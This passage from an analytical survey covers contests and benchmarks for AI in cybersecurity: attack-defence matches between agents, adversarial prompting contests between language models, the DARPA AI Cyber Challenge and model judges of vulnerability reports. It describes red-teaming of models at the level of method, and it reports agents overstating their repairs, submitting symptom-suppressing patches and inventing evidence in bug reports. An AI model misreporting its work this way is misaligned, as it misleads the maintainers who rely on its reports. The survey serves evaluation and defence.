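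A bad task could distort the results, for example if no patch could close the hole without breaking the service. Fourteen of the tasks came from earlier hacking contests, and 26 used published vulnerabilities in real open-source software. AI agents prepared the tasks, and the researchers built each one in a flawed and a repaired version. An automatic validator required the exploit to work on the flawed version and fail on the repaired one, with the service functioning in both. One reviewing agent then checked whether the task followed the rules, another whether a system could cheat, and a third whether the flaw was exploitable. A referee agent ruled on the result, and a task could go through up to four rounds of revision before people made the final inspection.

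The first of these steps is the most reliable because running the exploit on both versions produces ground truth. The reviewing agents look for problems that no exploit can test for, such as an unintended shortcut to the flag, but their verdicts can be wrong in the same ways as any model judge's.

### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Contests seem well suited to testing whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, a question that interests governments and companies. Early tests without a live rival favoured defence. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave agents separate tasks of exploiting and patching 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. OpenAI's Codex patched 90% and exploited 32.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The researchers' own agents were about equally good at both, which suggests that the balance between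 attack and defence depends on more than the model.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, put the question to a live test in 23 attack-and-defence matches of 15 minutes each. Every team consisted of an attacking agent and a defending agent, and all of them used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The 23 matches give 46 team results:

| What counts as success | Teams | Share |
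|---|---|---|
| Attack: gained access to the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: patched, and kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: patched, stayed available, and no opponent got in | 7 | 15.2% |

On the loosest definition of success, defence succeeds almost twice as often as attack, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0193). But patching only one of several vulnerabilities still leaves attackers a way in. More than half of the 25 patching teams also failed to keep their service fully available, sometimes for reasons largely unrelated to the patch, such as a mistaken change to the remote login settings. When the definition includes availability, attack succeeds slightly more often than defence, and on the strictest definition it succeeds nearly twice as often, but neither difference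 is statistically significant.

The defenders also started with an advantage unrelated to skill, because they had administrator access to their own machine while the attackers knew only their target's network address. The strictest definition of a successful defence credits the defender whenever the opponent failed to get in, even if the opponent was incompetent.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper about European product-security law, cites these matches as evidence of "an equilibrium, not an attacker runaway". That reads too much into a non-significant result. With 13 successes for attack and 7 for defence among 46 teams, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about 4 percentage points in favour of defence to about 30 in favour of attack. The result is therefore consistent with either a balance or a large advantage for attackers.

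Judging by the platform's own points would lead to yet another conclusion. A team could earn up to 300 points for stealing flags and up to 200 for availability. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and only three of the 11 victories came from capturing a flag. On a machine called Jaeden, both teams broke in and patched, and one won 143 to 85 only because its service had been up longer. On another, Ashlee, one team gained 100 points for stealing a flag but lost 100 for availability, and drew with an opponent that hadn't stolen or patched anything.

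### Contests fought with text

Many systems that companies now have to defend are language models. An attacker may not need a flaw in the code, because well-chosen text can get a model to reveal a secret or approve something it should reject. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) staged such contests among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attacked each of the three, including itself, in five battles per scenario across 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 battles. In each scenario, an ordinary program checked whether the defender's output broke a stated rule.

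The attacker had up to 15 attempts per battle and could see how the defender had responded to earlier ones. The defender had no memory of earlier attempts. After one attempt, attackers had succeeded in 0% of battles against Claude and GPT and 1% against Gemini. After 15, they had succeeded in 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. All three defenders would therefore have looked nearly perfect in a test that stopped after one attempt. The attacker's memory seems to explain the increase. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without that history won none with the same number of attempts.

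A model with a low average failure rate can still fail often in a particular scenario. Claude had the lowest overall failure rate, but when Jain and colleagues ran more battles in a scenario about protecting a password, it failed in 30 of 60, compared with six for GPT and three for Gemini. In a scenario where the attacker forged a reviewer's approval of a scientific paper, Gemini failed in 26 of 60, GPT in one and Claude in none.

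Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs against each defender as the best single attacker did. Some of this gain may come from extra battles, because the three attackers fought three times as many and Jain and colleagues did not give a single attacker the same number. Replaying successful inputs gave better evidence that different defenders need different attacks. The inputs worked again on the same defender in 67.2% of trials, but on another defender in only 11.8%.

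A defender of this kind could also win by refusing everything, just as a contestant in the Cyber Grand Challenge could have submitted a program that did nothing. Jain and colleagues ran an open competition on a single model and also tested the defenders on ordinary requests. The median team gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of these requests on the first try, so most defenders did not achieve their security by refusing ordinary requests.

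When an attack fails, the record usually does not show whether the attack was weak or the defence was strong. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents a platform that separates the two explanations. An attacking system sends text to a target model, and a defending system screens the target's input, its output, or both. If the defence blocks an attack, the platform still runs it on the target and scores the response to measure what the attack would have done, but does not deliver the response to anyone. The researchers also plant invented secrets in the target so that they can distinguish real leaks, which contain a planted secret, from confidential-looking replies that the model may have made up.

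For each round, Shen and colleagues then record whether the defence blocked the attack or altered the reply, the target refused without help, or the attack succeeded. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defence achieved a perfect defence rate of 1.000. But the target model had refused all 30 attacks without help, so the share of rounds in which the defence stopped the attack was 0.000. The same thing happened with a different target. Anyone who bought the defence because of its perfect rate and used it with a more compliant model would have had no protection.

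The separation is incomplete when a defence rewrites an attack before passing it on, because the platform then runs only the rewritten version and the original gets no score. A model judge gives the remaining verdicts, unless the participants have declared a marker, such as a planted secret, that determines the result.

### What a ranking leaves open

Contest results are weak evidence of absolute security, and the simpler of CyberArena's two models shows why. This model, Bradley–Terry, gives each competitor a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. A wins 75% of the time whether the strengths are 3 and 1 or 300 and 100, so the results determine only the ratios between competitors' strengths. Twelve excellent defenders and twelve careless ones could produce the same table if the attackers they faced were better or worse in proportion.

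As the CyberArena researchers stress, a relative score has the advantage of never reaching a ceiling, because the opponents improve too. But because the score is relative, a company cannot read a system's rank as the chance that an intruder will get past it. *Adaptive Adversaries* warns against treating its results as general rankings of models, or zero observed successes as a guarantee.

A defender's score can depend heavily on which attacker it faces. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) examined a simulated network that researchers use to train automatic defenders, where scores fall further below zero as the damage grows. One defender averaged −187 against the standard attacker, −1,116 against another called Wrecker, and −104 against a third.

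The harness also affects results. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that matching a model with suitable software could change its results in attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6. In the competition that Jain and colleagues held, every team used the same model, but attackers' success varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the defending harness. CyberArena therefore ranks combinations of model and harness, and a buyer who runs the winning model in different software is using a combination that the contest did not test.

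Most importantly, a contest can only count the flaws that a competitor exploits. In Balassone and colleagues' matches, one machine, called Maryam, was vulnerable by design, like all the others. Neither team found a vulnerability in its own copy, patched anything, or broke into the other team's copy. Both finished with 200 points, full marks for defence.

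## Testing an AI-written fix with other systems' attacks

When more systems search a program, they are less likely to all miss its flaws, as both teams did with Maryam. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) used this by testing each system's patches against the proofs of vulnerability that any team had found.

Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their cyber reasoning systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenge projects. Each project was real open-source software in C or Java, such as the network analyser Wireshark. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, writes that the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. The main account of the results comes from Zhang and colleagues, who include members of the winning team and of the company that ran the contest. They report that the organisers scored only 48 projects, because the other five lacked the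 small programs that a fuzzer uses to feed in inputs. The 48 contained 63 planted vulnerabilities. The organisers had most of these written by hand, modelled on old flaws, so that a language model could not recall a published fix.

A system could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on an alert | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 |

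An alert is a warning from a tool that reads code without running it, and the system had to decide whether the warning was valid. A bundle links the proof, patch and alert that concern the same flaw. The organisers weighted submissions by how much developer time they would save or waste, so a patch was worth more than a proof, and a system lost points for a wrong bundle. Submissions other than bundles earned full points if they arrived immediately and half if they arrived just before the deadline, 6 or 12 hours after the task opened.

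According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and the average task cost about $152. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

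### Replaying every team's proofs

In the semifinal, a system could get credit for a patch only if it had also found a proof of the vulnerability. This put systems that were good at patching but poor at searching at a disadvantage. For the final, the organisers tested patches as follows:

1. They released a project to all seven systems.
2. Each system searched the project for vulnerabilities and submitted the proofs it found.
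3. Any system could submit a patch, even for a flaw that it had no proof of.
4. The organisers tested the patch with the proofs from all the teams, and also required the program to keep working.
5. After the contest, people reviewed the patches by hand.

Three teams built systems that could patch a suspected flaw without a proof, and sometimes this happened by accident. The organisers had planted five similar flaws in one long function of shadowsocks-libev, a networking program. Three systems patched some of these without proofs, although two of the three always needed a proof to start writing a patch. They had begun with a flaw they could prove, recognised the pattern and repaired every instance. Under the semifinal's rule, they would have got no credit for the extra repairs.

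Rivals' proofs test a patch better than a system's own proof does, because a system usually bases its patch on the proof it has found. If that proof reaches the flaw by one route, the system may block only that route. The patch will then pass a test with the same proof even though other routes remain open. A rival that searched separately may have found one of them.

*PatchBench* includes a real bug from mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program calls a function with 14 or fewer arguments, mruby's compiler passes them one by one. With 15 or more, it has to pack them into an array. For one kind of assignment, the compiler applied the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. When the program ran, mruby treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it should not have touched.

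Suppose system A finds a proof that triggers the flaw by assigning to part of a string. It adds a check to the code that reads the arguments for strings, so that mruby stops if the value is not an array. A runs its proof again, mruby no longer crashes, and the patch passes. Rival B has triggered the same flaw by assigning to part of an array, which uses different code. When the organisers run B's proof on A's patched program, mruby still reads the wrong memory, so the patch fails. The two rivals are invented, but an AI agent did write this patch. The mruby developers corrected the limit in the compiler, which removes the cause for both strings and arrays.

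B's proof would still not expose everything wrong with A's patch. If the first argument is an array, A's check succeeds and mruby treats that array as the whole list of arguments. The program then calculates with the wrong values without crashing.

The researchers behind *PatchBench* measured how much extra proofs add, using fuzzers instead of rival systems. Ten minutes of fuzzing close to the original exploit's path produced a median of 33 new variants per vulnerability, and ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing produced four. They then tested 11 agents on 213 patching tasks. These are the results for two of the three best:

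| Test | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch stops the original exploit | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Patch also stops every variant | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| Patch also preserves normal behaviour | 59.2% | 56.8% |

The researchers chose flaws whose cause lay away from where the program crashed, so the drop would probably be smaller for a typical flaw. Extra attacks account for only about 40% of the drop for Codex and just over half for Claude Code. Most of the tests behind the last row run the patched program on harmless inputs and compare the results with those from a correctly patched copy. A benchmark can supply such a copy, but someone deciding whether to accept a new patch does not have one.

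### Patches that pass every automatic check

Team Atlanta, who won the final, say a patch that stops the proof is only "likely correct", because wrapping a Java program in code that catches every error could also stop it without fixing the bug. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winners' patching system, explains that stopping the proof and passing functional tests was not enough to earn points, because the organisers reviewed patches by hand.

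To find out how often such patches occur, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted vulnerabilities, with the organisers' proofs and the crash reports, to two simpler agents: Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. Two experts then reviewed the patches that compiled, stopped the proof from working and passed the project's tests. They found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches were wrong (37.7%), as were 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6%). The review took about a week of one person's time for each agent, while the language models cost $120 and $222.

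Some of these patches only suppressed the symptom. Certain files could send PDFBox, a Java library for PDF documents, into an endless loop, and a common patch capped the number of repetitions without correcting the cause of the loop. Other patches were incomplete. Another planted flaw in PDFBox let a malicious document make it fetch outside resources, and some patches tightened the settings of the component responsible but left out a critical one.

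Other patches introduced new bugs. One patch to libavif, an image library, stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels used to calculate them. In systemd, which manages services on Linux computers, a flaw made the program free the same piece of memory twice. A patch removed a call that freed memory, and the program then failed to release memory it had finished with.

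More attacks would help with only some of these errors, because no exploit would reveal that a picture has the wrong colours. But a rival's proof might have exposed the missing setting in PDFBox, and the contest's own test might have caught more of the incomplete fixes, since this experiment used only the organisers' proofs.

The agents have since improved. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten combinations of agent and model from February 2026, tested on the same 63 vulnerabilities. The best combinations repaired about 45 correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. The earlier figure pooled three runs and the newer ones come from one, so the comparison may understate the improvement. Among patches that passed every automatic check, about 20% of those from the best combinations were still wrong, as were about 40%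 of those from the weakest.

Team Atlanta reviewed all 630 results by hand and sorted the 145 wrong patches by type. The most common error, found in 55 patches, was changing the program's normal behavior, which attacking the program is unlikely to expose. In 38 patches, the fix suppressed symptoms, and in 28 a check was missing or too weak. Some patches fell into more than one group. The reviewers could not agree on whether four patches were correct.

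They also gave a model several patches that had all passed the automatic checks and asked it to choose the best. This did at least as well as the best single agent in almost every comparison, and using more than three candidates brought no reliable improvement. Team Atlanta suggest that a clean repair stands out next to one that merely suppresses the crash. Selection helps only if at least one candidate is correct.

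### How accurate the finalists' patches were

The final scores are a poor guide to the quality of the patches. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin largely because their system kept running. Zhang and colleagues think that the systems built by Trail of Bits and Theori probably stopped scoring because Wireshark filled their disks, since its compiled files took up about a terabyte. The share of submitted patches that the organisers accepted is more informative:

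| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute Shellphish's 100% to strict filtering and to which challenges its system happened to patch, and they warn against reading it as proof that the system had solved the problem. The figure also comes from only 11 patches. A system whose patches are right 76% of the time would get all 11 right about once in twenty attempts, so the result does not show that Shellphish's patches were more reliable than Team Atlanta's.

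Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems tested a patch with several proofs, fuzzed the patched program, had a language model review the patch for signs that it was superficial, or combined these practices. Team Atlanta's system used a single proof while writing a patch, to save time, and then tested the result with every proof it had before submitting. Shellphish's system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. Such fuzzing can find a route that no earlier proof took, or a crash that the patch introduced, but five minutes is a short time, and a fuzzer generally detects only failures such as crashes.

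It is hard to say how much these practices helped, because nobody has tested them one at a time in otherwise identical systems. Theori's system also tested its patches with every proof it had, and Fuzzing Brain's used both a model judge and brief fuzzing on patches written without a proof, yet these two teams had the lowest accuracy. Most of their wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, perhaps because several processes were writing patches at once and nothing removed the duplicates. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* explains that the team's system guarded against this by first checking whether a patch it had already submitted stopped the new proof. If so, the system wrote no further patch.

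The scoring rules also did little to discourage guessing. On each challenge, the organisers reduced a system's points according to the share of its submissions that were wrong. A system lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% of its points at 50%, and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a loss equal to the error rate raised to the fourth power (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 and 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

Suppose a system has earned 2 points for a proof and is considering a doubtful patch worth 6. If the patch is wrong, half of the system's submissions are wrong and it loses 6% of its 2 points, or 0.12, whereas a correct patch adds 6 points. Submitting therefore raises its expected score as long as the patch has more than about a 2% chance of being right. If only 2% of patches were right, a maintainer would have to read about fifty to find a good one, and would soon stop reading them.

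Repeated guessing could eventually lower a team's rank. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so it would have placed second without the penalty. Trail of Bits had suspected this before the data came out. But Fuzzing Brain lost only 13.5 points after submitting 46 wrong patches, partly because the organisers calculated accuracy separately for each challenge, so bad patches on one challenge did not reduce the points earned on others.

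### Verdicts on alerts

The contest can also be used to compare checkers that wait for a working proof with those that rely on a model's judgement. The organisers sent out 13 alerts, of which eight were valid.

The systems built by Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain relied mainly on proofs, declaring an alert valid when it matched a flaw for which they had a proof. Trail of Bits' system gave only one verdict, which was correct, and Fuzzing Brain's proof-based verdicts were also all correct. Team Atlanta's system gave eight verdicts, two of which were false acceptances because it had matched genuine proofs to invalid alerts. A proof shows that a program has a flaw, but the checker must also establish that the alert describes that flaw.

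Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug left the decision mainly to a language model, which could also declare an alert invalid. Both systems judged all 13 alerts. Shellphish's got nine right and 42-b3yond-6ug's got ten, only modestly better than calling every alert valid, which would have been right eight times. Thirteen alerts are too few to show which method is more accurate.

The clearer difference is in coverage. None of the three systems that relied on proofs could reject an alert, because failing to find an exploit does not prove there is no flaw. They gave no verdict in such cases, so a maintainer could not tell an invalid alert from a real flaw that nobody had managed to trigger. The contest did not directly penalise missing verdicts, but it rewarded answers, and 42-b3yond-6ug earned the most points for alerts, 9.7 compared with 1.0 for Trail of Bits.

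Bundles worked better, with 91 of 99 correct. The systems usually wrote a patch in response to a particular proof, so the link between the two was already established. Of the eight incorrect bundles, seven failed because the patch was bad and only one because the system had linked the wrong items.

### Attacking the patch itself

Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge searched the original program and could not study another team's patch for a way around it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a future format in which systems attack their competitors' patches. CyberArena comes fairly close, since its competitors attack services that their opponents have patched, but each also has to defend its own service.

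Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, ran an experiment much closer to this proposal. They used five pieces of software with flaws that had no published fix. A defending agent changed the code, and an attacking agent could then read the patch and try to get past it. The defender saw the attacker's exploits and could try again, so both sides adapted over many rounds. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and submitted a change to the code.

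That figure does not measure how often attackers can break good patches, because the researchers also counted a round as a win for the attacker if the patch did not compile or broke the program. They examined only five rounds closely enough to see what had happened to the patch. In one of these, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and succeeded in another way. The rounds also built on one another, so one persistent weakness could decide several of them. In addition, 25 of the 117 rounds used two programs that were exceptionally hard to repair. In separate tests, seven AI systems earned no credit for repairing either one.

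The defenders' own assessments would have been misleading. In their wider tests on the five programs, the researchers checked 12 cases in which an agent had reported a complete repair. Nine of these had received less than full credit.

Heldt and colleagues also checked whether other exploits worked after the original one had failed, which is more like replaying rivals' proofs. At least one did in 92 of 524 tests, or 18%, although some of these tests ran while the defender was partway through a repair. *PatchBench* found a similar rate for Codex, with about 16% of the patches that stopped the original exploit failing against a variant. When Iranmanesh and colleagues had an agent attack each new patch directly, it got past the patch in up to 41% of runs. The rate may be higher because an attacker that can study a patch finds holes that replayed exploits miss, but the three studies also used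 different programs and models, which could explain the gap.

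## When one model judges another's security findings

An exploit that gets past a patch proves that the patch fails, but many reported flaws never get such a decisive test. Triggering the flaw may require a setup that is expensive to rebuild, or the exploit may work without settling whether the behaviour counts as a vulnerability. Someone then has to judge the report, and companies increasingly ask a model to do this first. Here, the generator's output is the report. Passing a report of a flaw that doesn't exist is a false acceptance, and rejecting a true report is a false alarm, although security teams usually use "false alarm" for the bogus report itself.

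### From candidate to confirmed finding

AWS's *The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud computing company, gives an example that shows what the judge has to do. A web application takes a visitor's input and uses it to query a database. This looks like SQL injection, an attack in which the visitor smuggles database commands into the input. But the program uses a parameterised query, which makes the database treat the input purely as data, so the attack can't work. A typical pipeline would handle the case like this:

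1. A model scans the code and proposes a vulnerability, here an SQL injection.
2. A second model, or the same one in a fresh session, tries to refute the proposal. If it follows the input all the way to the database, it finds the parameterised query and rejects the finding.
3. If the finding survives, an agent runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and tries to trigger the flaw.
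4. A person reads what is left and decides what to fix.

Products emphasise different steps. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes a tool that first writes a threat model, an account of what the software must protect and how it is designed to do so. Aardvark then compares each code change with that model, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in a sandbox, and attaches a patch for a person to review. OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security in March 2026. Google's CodeMender also attempts an exploit.

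Others put more weight on refutation. At Cloudflare, each agent looks for one class of attack, adversarial validators try to disprove the findings, and a new agent checks those that remain against the source code again. Anthropic's *Claude Security* has Claude re-examine each result to prove or disprove it. The bank Capital One released a similar tool, VulnHunter, in July 2026. *Capital One's Security Agent Tries to Disprove Its Own Findings* (Schmalbach, 2026) quotes the tool's instruction to its verifier: "try to DISPROVE each one".

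The wording matters because a model asked neutrally tends to agree that there is a flaw. Trail of Bits warns in its published checking procedure that language models are biased towards seeing bugs and overrating their severity. The procedure has the checker first restate the claim in its own words, on the grounds that half of all false findings stop making sense when restated.

The sandbox helps only if something other than the model reads the result. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) argues in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that letting models run commands and try to confirm their findings will not eliminate false ones. A model can also make up the evidence. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, describes one such report in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report attributed the vulnerability to a function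 that did not exist and included a debugging session that had never taken place. Cloudflare's later pipeline uses an ordinary program to check the line numbers and functions that a finding cites, which would have caught the missing function.

### How many findings survive

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. Its models search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and outside security firms try to reproduce a portion of what they find. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gave these totals on 2 November 2026:

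| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates proposed by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The biggest drop, from the first row to the second, consists mostly of findings still waiting for review. The firms had not reviewed 31,590 findings and had rejected only 367. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers, so nearly two thirds of the reports that maintainers received came without the firms' check.

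The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. That rate can't be applied to all the candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the ones that look most serious. "Valid" is also a generous category, since it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the code.

Models are much worse at judging a bug's severity than at judging whether it exists. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 90.6% were valid, but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic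 Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic's *triage*, a set of instructions for sorting findings, accordingly has the model ignore the scanner's severity rating and assess from scratch how exploitable each flaw is.

Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also doubts the high rate of valid findings, because Anthropic's public ledger then held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This objection is weak because many withdrawn findings may be real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry counts as withdrawn if it duplicates a known issue or if an edit to its details gave it a new entry. Schneier makes a better objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its figures. Anthropic does this to give maintainers time to fix the flaws,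 but it still prevents outside scrutiny.

The dashboard has no row for step 2, so it doesn't show how many findings a second model threw out or how many of those were real. OpenAI's figures don't show this either. Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of test projects, but a tool that flagged every line would find 100%. OpenAI later reported that the rate of false findings had fallen by more than half, which could mean from 80% to just under 40% or from 10% to just under 5%. It also reported 792 critical findings in 1.2 million code changes scanned, and took the low proportion as a sign that the tool produces little noise. But most of the flags could be wrong even if the tool flags few changes.

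### Why an accurate judge can be wrong half the time

Suppose a scanner proposes 1,000 vulnerabilities, of which 100 are real, and a judge accepts 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. The judge then accepts 90 real findings and 90 of the 900 false ones. Half of the findings it accepts are false, even though it judges 90% of all findings correctly.

In general, if a share r of the candidates is real, and the judge accepts a share s of the real ones and f of the false ones, then the share of accepted findings that are real is

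rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

When real findings are rare, f matters far more than s, because it applies to a much larger group. AWS measured both rates for 12 models with its Deception Benchmark, in which half the code samples are vulnerable and the other half only look it. Each model judged a sample in a single pass without tools, either directly or with a prompt that demanded proof of an exploit. Applied to the same 1,000 candidates, some of those rates give:

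| Judge | Real findings passed, of 100 | False findings passed, of 900 | Share of passed findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical judge above | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, proof demanded | 66 | 91 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5, proof demanded | 83 | 224 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 95 | 374 | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | 99 | 833 | 11% |

Demanding proof made all 12 models accept fewer false findings and miss more real ones. No model got both error rates below 10%.

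These rates are probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, since AWS discarded samples that models got right easily. But a judge in a pipeline also sees few easy cases, because a model has already misjudged every false finding that reaches it.

If a second judge had the same 90% and 10% rates and its errors were independent of the first judge's, 81 real findings and only nine false ones would get past both. AWS is sceptical that asking the model again achieves this, because it samples the same judgement, and a model that can't tell a working safeguard from a broken one the first time won't be able to the second time.

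If 942 of the 1,000 candidates were instead real, the rate the outside firms found for Anthropic, the hypothetical judge would reject 52 of the 58 false findings but also 94 real ones. Nearly two thirds of the findings it rejected would be real flaws, which would be lost if nobody read the rejections. Whether a judge of a given accuracy is worth using therefore depends on how accurate the scanner already is. *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026) lists AI analysers that dismiss valid reports among the technology's drawbacks.

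### From invented bugs to overrated ones

Even in early bug-finding models, catching more real bugs meant reporting more imaginary ones. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into the code, described them, and compared models' critiques. McAleese and colleagues, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), found that the trained critics caught more bugs than people paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also described bugs that weren't there, which could mislead people who trusted it. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones than it did.

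Open-source maintainers have also received reports of imaginary bugs. Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of the security reports curl received in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop", and only about 5% of all reports identified genuine vulnerabilities. In February 2026, curl's maintainers stopped paying rewards for reports.

The invented bugs largely disappeared that spring. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16% by April, and reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them showed signs of AI use. The maintainers' work did not decrease, because a plausible report takes longer to dismiss than an absurd one. Stenberg's slides put the time for each at hours to days. In October curl began handling reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders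 could help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) attributes the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports.

What remained was mostly a problem of classification. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl a single email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers' verdicts, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sets out, were:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
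|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one had the problem backwards. Its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability that it warned about.

Only 11% of these findings were vulnerabilities, far below the 94.2% that the outside firms confirmed, but 41 of the 45 (91%) did identify a real problem. Most of the gap may exist because the firms count a flaw as valid even if the maintainer won't treat it as a security issue. Curl had also recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity. Other projects may well see a higher share of vulnerabilities, since curl is unusually well tested.

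An earlier scan of curl comes closer to testing the model as a judge. In May 2026 somebody with access to Mythos Preview used it to examine the code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to the report, the model had rechecked each candidate against the source code before recording it. The maintainers accepted one. A second was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Five findings are too few to estimate a rate, but the last three show one way such a check can fail. Rereading the source code could not reveal these mistakes, because the relevant information was in the documentation.

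### What the judge compares a finding with

Zietsman (2026) argues that when one model reviews another's code without a specification, it can only check whether the code is consistent with itself, because it has no information about what the code was meant to do. A reviewing model from a different company may overlook different mistakes, but it still lacks that information. Zietsman's remedy is an executable specification, a statement of required behaviour that a computer can run as a test.

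The 2016 plexus-utils patch looks sensible from the code alone, but a reviewer who also has the rule "no entry may write outside the target folder" can look for an entry that breaks it.

Zietsman tested the idea on small Python functions, each with one planted bug. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Claude reviewed five functions five times each, without a specification, and caught the bug every time. This result contradicts the simple form of the argument. A model has seen many leap-year functions in training, and that knowledge serves as a reference from outside the code.

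Zietsman therefore narrowed the claim to rules that a reviewer can't infer from the code and may never have learned. The next experiment used conventions from fields such as insurance and finance. At first the comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with the comments. After Zietsman made the comments neutral, Claude still caught three of the five bugs every time and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never caught the fifth, a wrong method of estimating interest rates between two known values. In all five reviews, Claude raised a different concern and declared the function correct.

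A third experiment tested four models, two of them from the Claude family, on five more bugs. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30 instead of the other way round. Google's Gemini caught the swap in all five runs, while Claude defended the swapped figures as the official rule in all five. Another function broke the medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury can't be the principal diagnosis. None of the four models caught this error in any of 20 reviews.

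The executable specifications caught every bug, but this was almost guaranteed because Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. A real specification may omit the case that matters, or it may be wrong, in which case incorrect code can pass the test. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that a reviewer's success depends on whether it knows the rule the code breaks, and that stating the rule in a comment can be enough for it to find the bug.

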